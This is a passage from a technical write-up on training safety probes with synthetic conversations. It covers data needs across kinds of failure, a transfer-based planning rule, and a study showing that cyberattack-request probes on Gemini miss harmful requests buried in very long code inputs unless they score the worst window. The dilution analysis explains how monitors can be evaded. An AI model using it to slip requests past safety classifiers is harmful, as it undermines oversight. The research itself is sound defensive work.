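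These small numbers don't describe synthetic-only training, because Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations per concept, from the same sources as the tests, to decide when to stop training. A developer who had those conversations could train on them instead. Training on real conversations gave an AUROC of 0.961 for high-stakes situations with 590 conversations, 0.948 for harmful replies with 170, and 0.969 for instruction following with 300, all higher than the scores for 590 synthetic conversations. The test data isn't entirely natural either, since some replies are templates or text that a language model rewrote.

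### Kinds of conversation that can't replace one another

Instruction following might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. To find out which, Checkervarty labelled each synthetic conversation with the test dataset it resembled. For each dataset, Checkervarty then trained separate probes on only the matching kind of conversation, on a mix of all kinds, and on all kinds except the matching one.

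| Median result | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Probes needed about the same number of examples to learn a single kind of each concept, but the concepts differed when the kinds were mixed. If examples of one of the six kinds of instruction failure can't replace examples of another, only a sixth of a mixed set helps with any one kind, so a probe needs six times as many conversations as it would with that kind alone. The median measured ratio was 5.3. (This differs from 117/11 because it is the median of the ratios for individual datasets and generators.) For high-stakes situations, where examples of one kind can almost fully replace examples of another, the ratio was 1.2.

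With mixed data, instruction following needed about 9.8 times as many conversations as the other two concepts, but with matching data it needed only about 1.6 times as many. Coverage accounts for the factor of 6 between these ratios, which is 79% of the difference between the concepts on a logarithmic scale. With conversations from the same sources as the tests, that share was 66%.

The kinds of instruction failure have little in common on the surface. They include refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, and answering the previous question again. A refusal has a recognisable form, but detecting a contradiction requires comparing the reply with the document. Consistent with this, a probe trained on refusals from the test sources performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure.

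Describing the kinds in the prompt therefore helped most where one kind couldn't replace another. With 590 conversations, it raised average AUROC by about 0.13 for instruction following, 0.06 for high-stakes situations, and less than 0.01 for harmful replies.

Checkervarty turns this into a planning rule that needs no deployment data. List the K kinds of conversation, generate examples of each, and train a probe on one kind. Let T be its AUROC on the other kinds. The mixed set then needs roughly

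1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many conversations as a single kind. The factor is 1 if transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K if transfer is no better than chance (T = 0.5). With generated conversations, it was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 8 of 13 datasets.

For instruction following, though, the rule gave a ratio of 3.0, while the median over the datasets was 6.3. Transfer between kinds of failure was higher among generated conversations (0.80) than among conversations from the test sources (0.59), possibly because generated failures of different kinds share cues that natural failures lack. A developer who measures transfer only on generated data may therefore underestimate how much is needed. The rule also covers only the kinds on the list, and the training data doesn't constrain the probe on any others.

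Larger training sets can't make up for unrealistic conversations. Synthetic data for instruction following levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.84 when it included only the matching kind, while conversations from the test sources reached 1.00. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the test conversations and wrote five prompts for each of six datasets. The choice of prompt changed the level by up to 0.23, but among prompts that stayed close to the dataset, the half-gain size varied by less than a factor of about 1.2. Developers can't write such prompts until they have seen deployment conversations.

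Wrong labels also limit performance. In one of the datasets of harmful replies, the average AUROC was only 0.736 with 590 synthetic conversations. Claude Opus 5 audited labels from that dataset and rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they described the user's request rather than the assistant's reply. Part of the loss therefore comes from a change in the labelling rule.

### Harmful requests inside long inputs

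Training data can also leave out inputs of certain lengths. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. Some of the test inputs contained a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of computer code, and comparable harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The shift is in length rather than from synthetic to real data, because the training set included expert-written requests and real user traffic, while the long test inputs were assembled artificially. The correct label doesn't depend on length, so this is close to pure covariate shift.

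| Probe | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention with rolling averages | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a long input dilutes a short request. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. The average is +2 in an input of 200 tokens, but about −0.999 in an input of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as for harmless code.

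Attention only delays the problem until inputs get longer. If each request token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets over 99% of the total weight in the short input but less than 2% in the long one.

The architectural fix is to score an input by its most suspicious passage. The probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so harmless text elsewhere can no longer dilute a harmful request. But a longer input also has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, 59% of harmless inputs would be flagged. Some of the other designs that Kramár and colleagues tried used the highest score of any single token. These missed none of the long harmful requests but flagged 44% or even 82% of long harmless inputs.

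Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for a full set of inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the training program has to keep moving them in and out.

Synthetic training texts are often shorter than the texts a classifier is later used on. In the high-stakes experiment, they were shorter than the texts in five of the six outside datasets. Simple averaging was still among the three best designs in that experiment, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Taking the maximum suits cyberattack requests because one harmful passage makes the whole input harmful, however much harmless code surrounds it.
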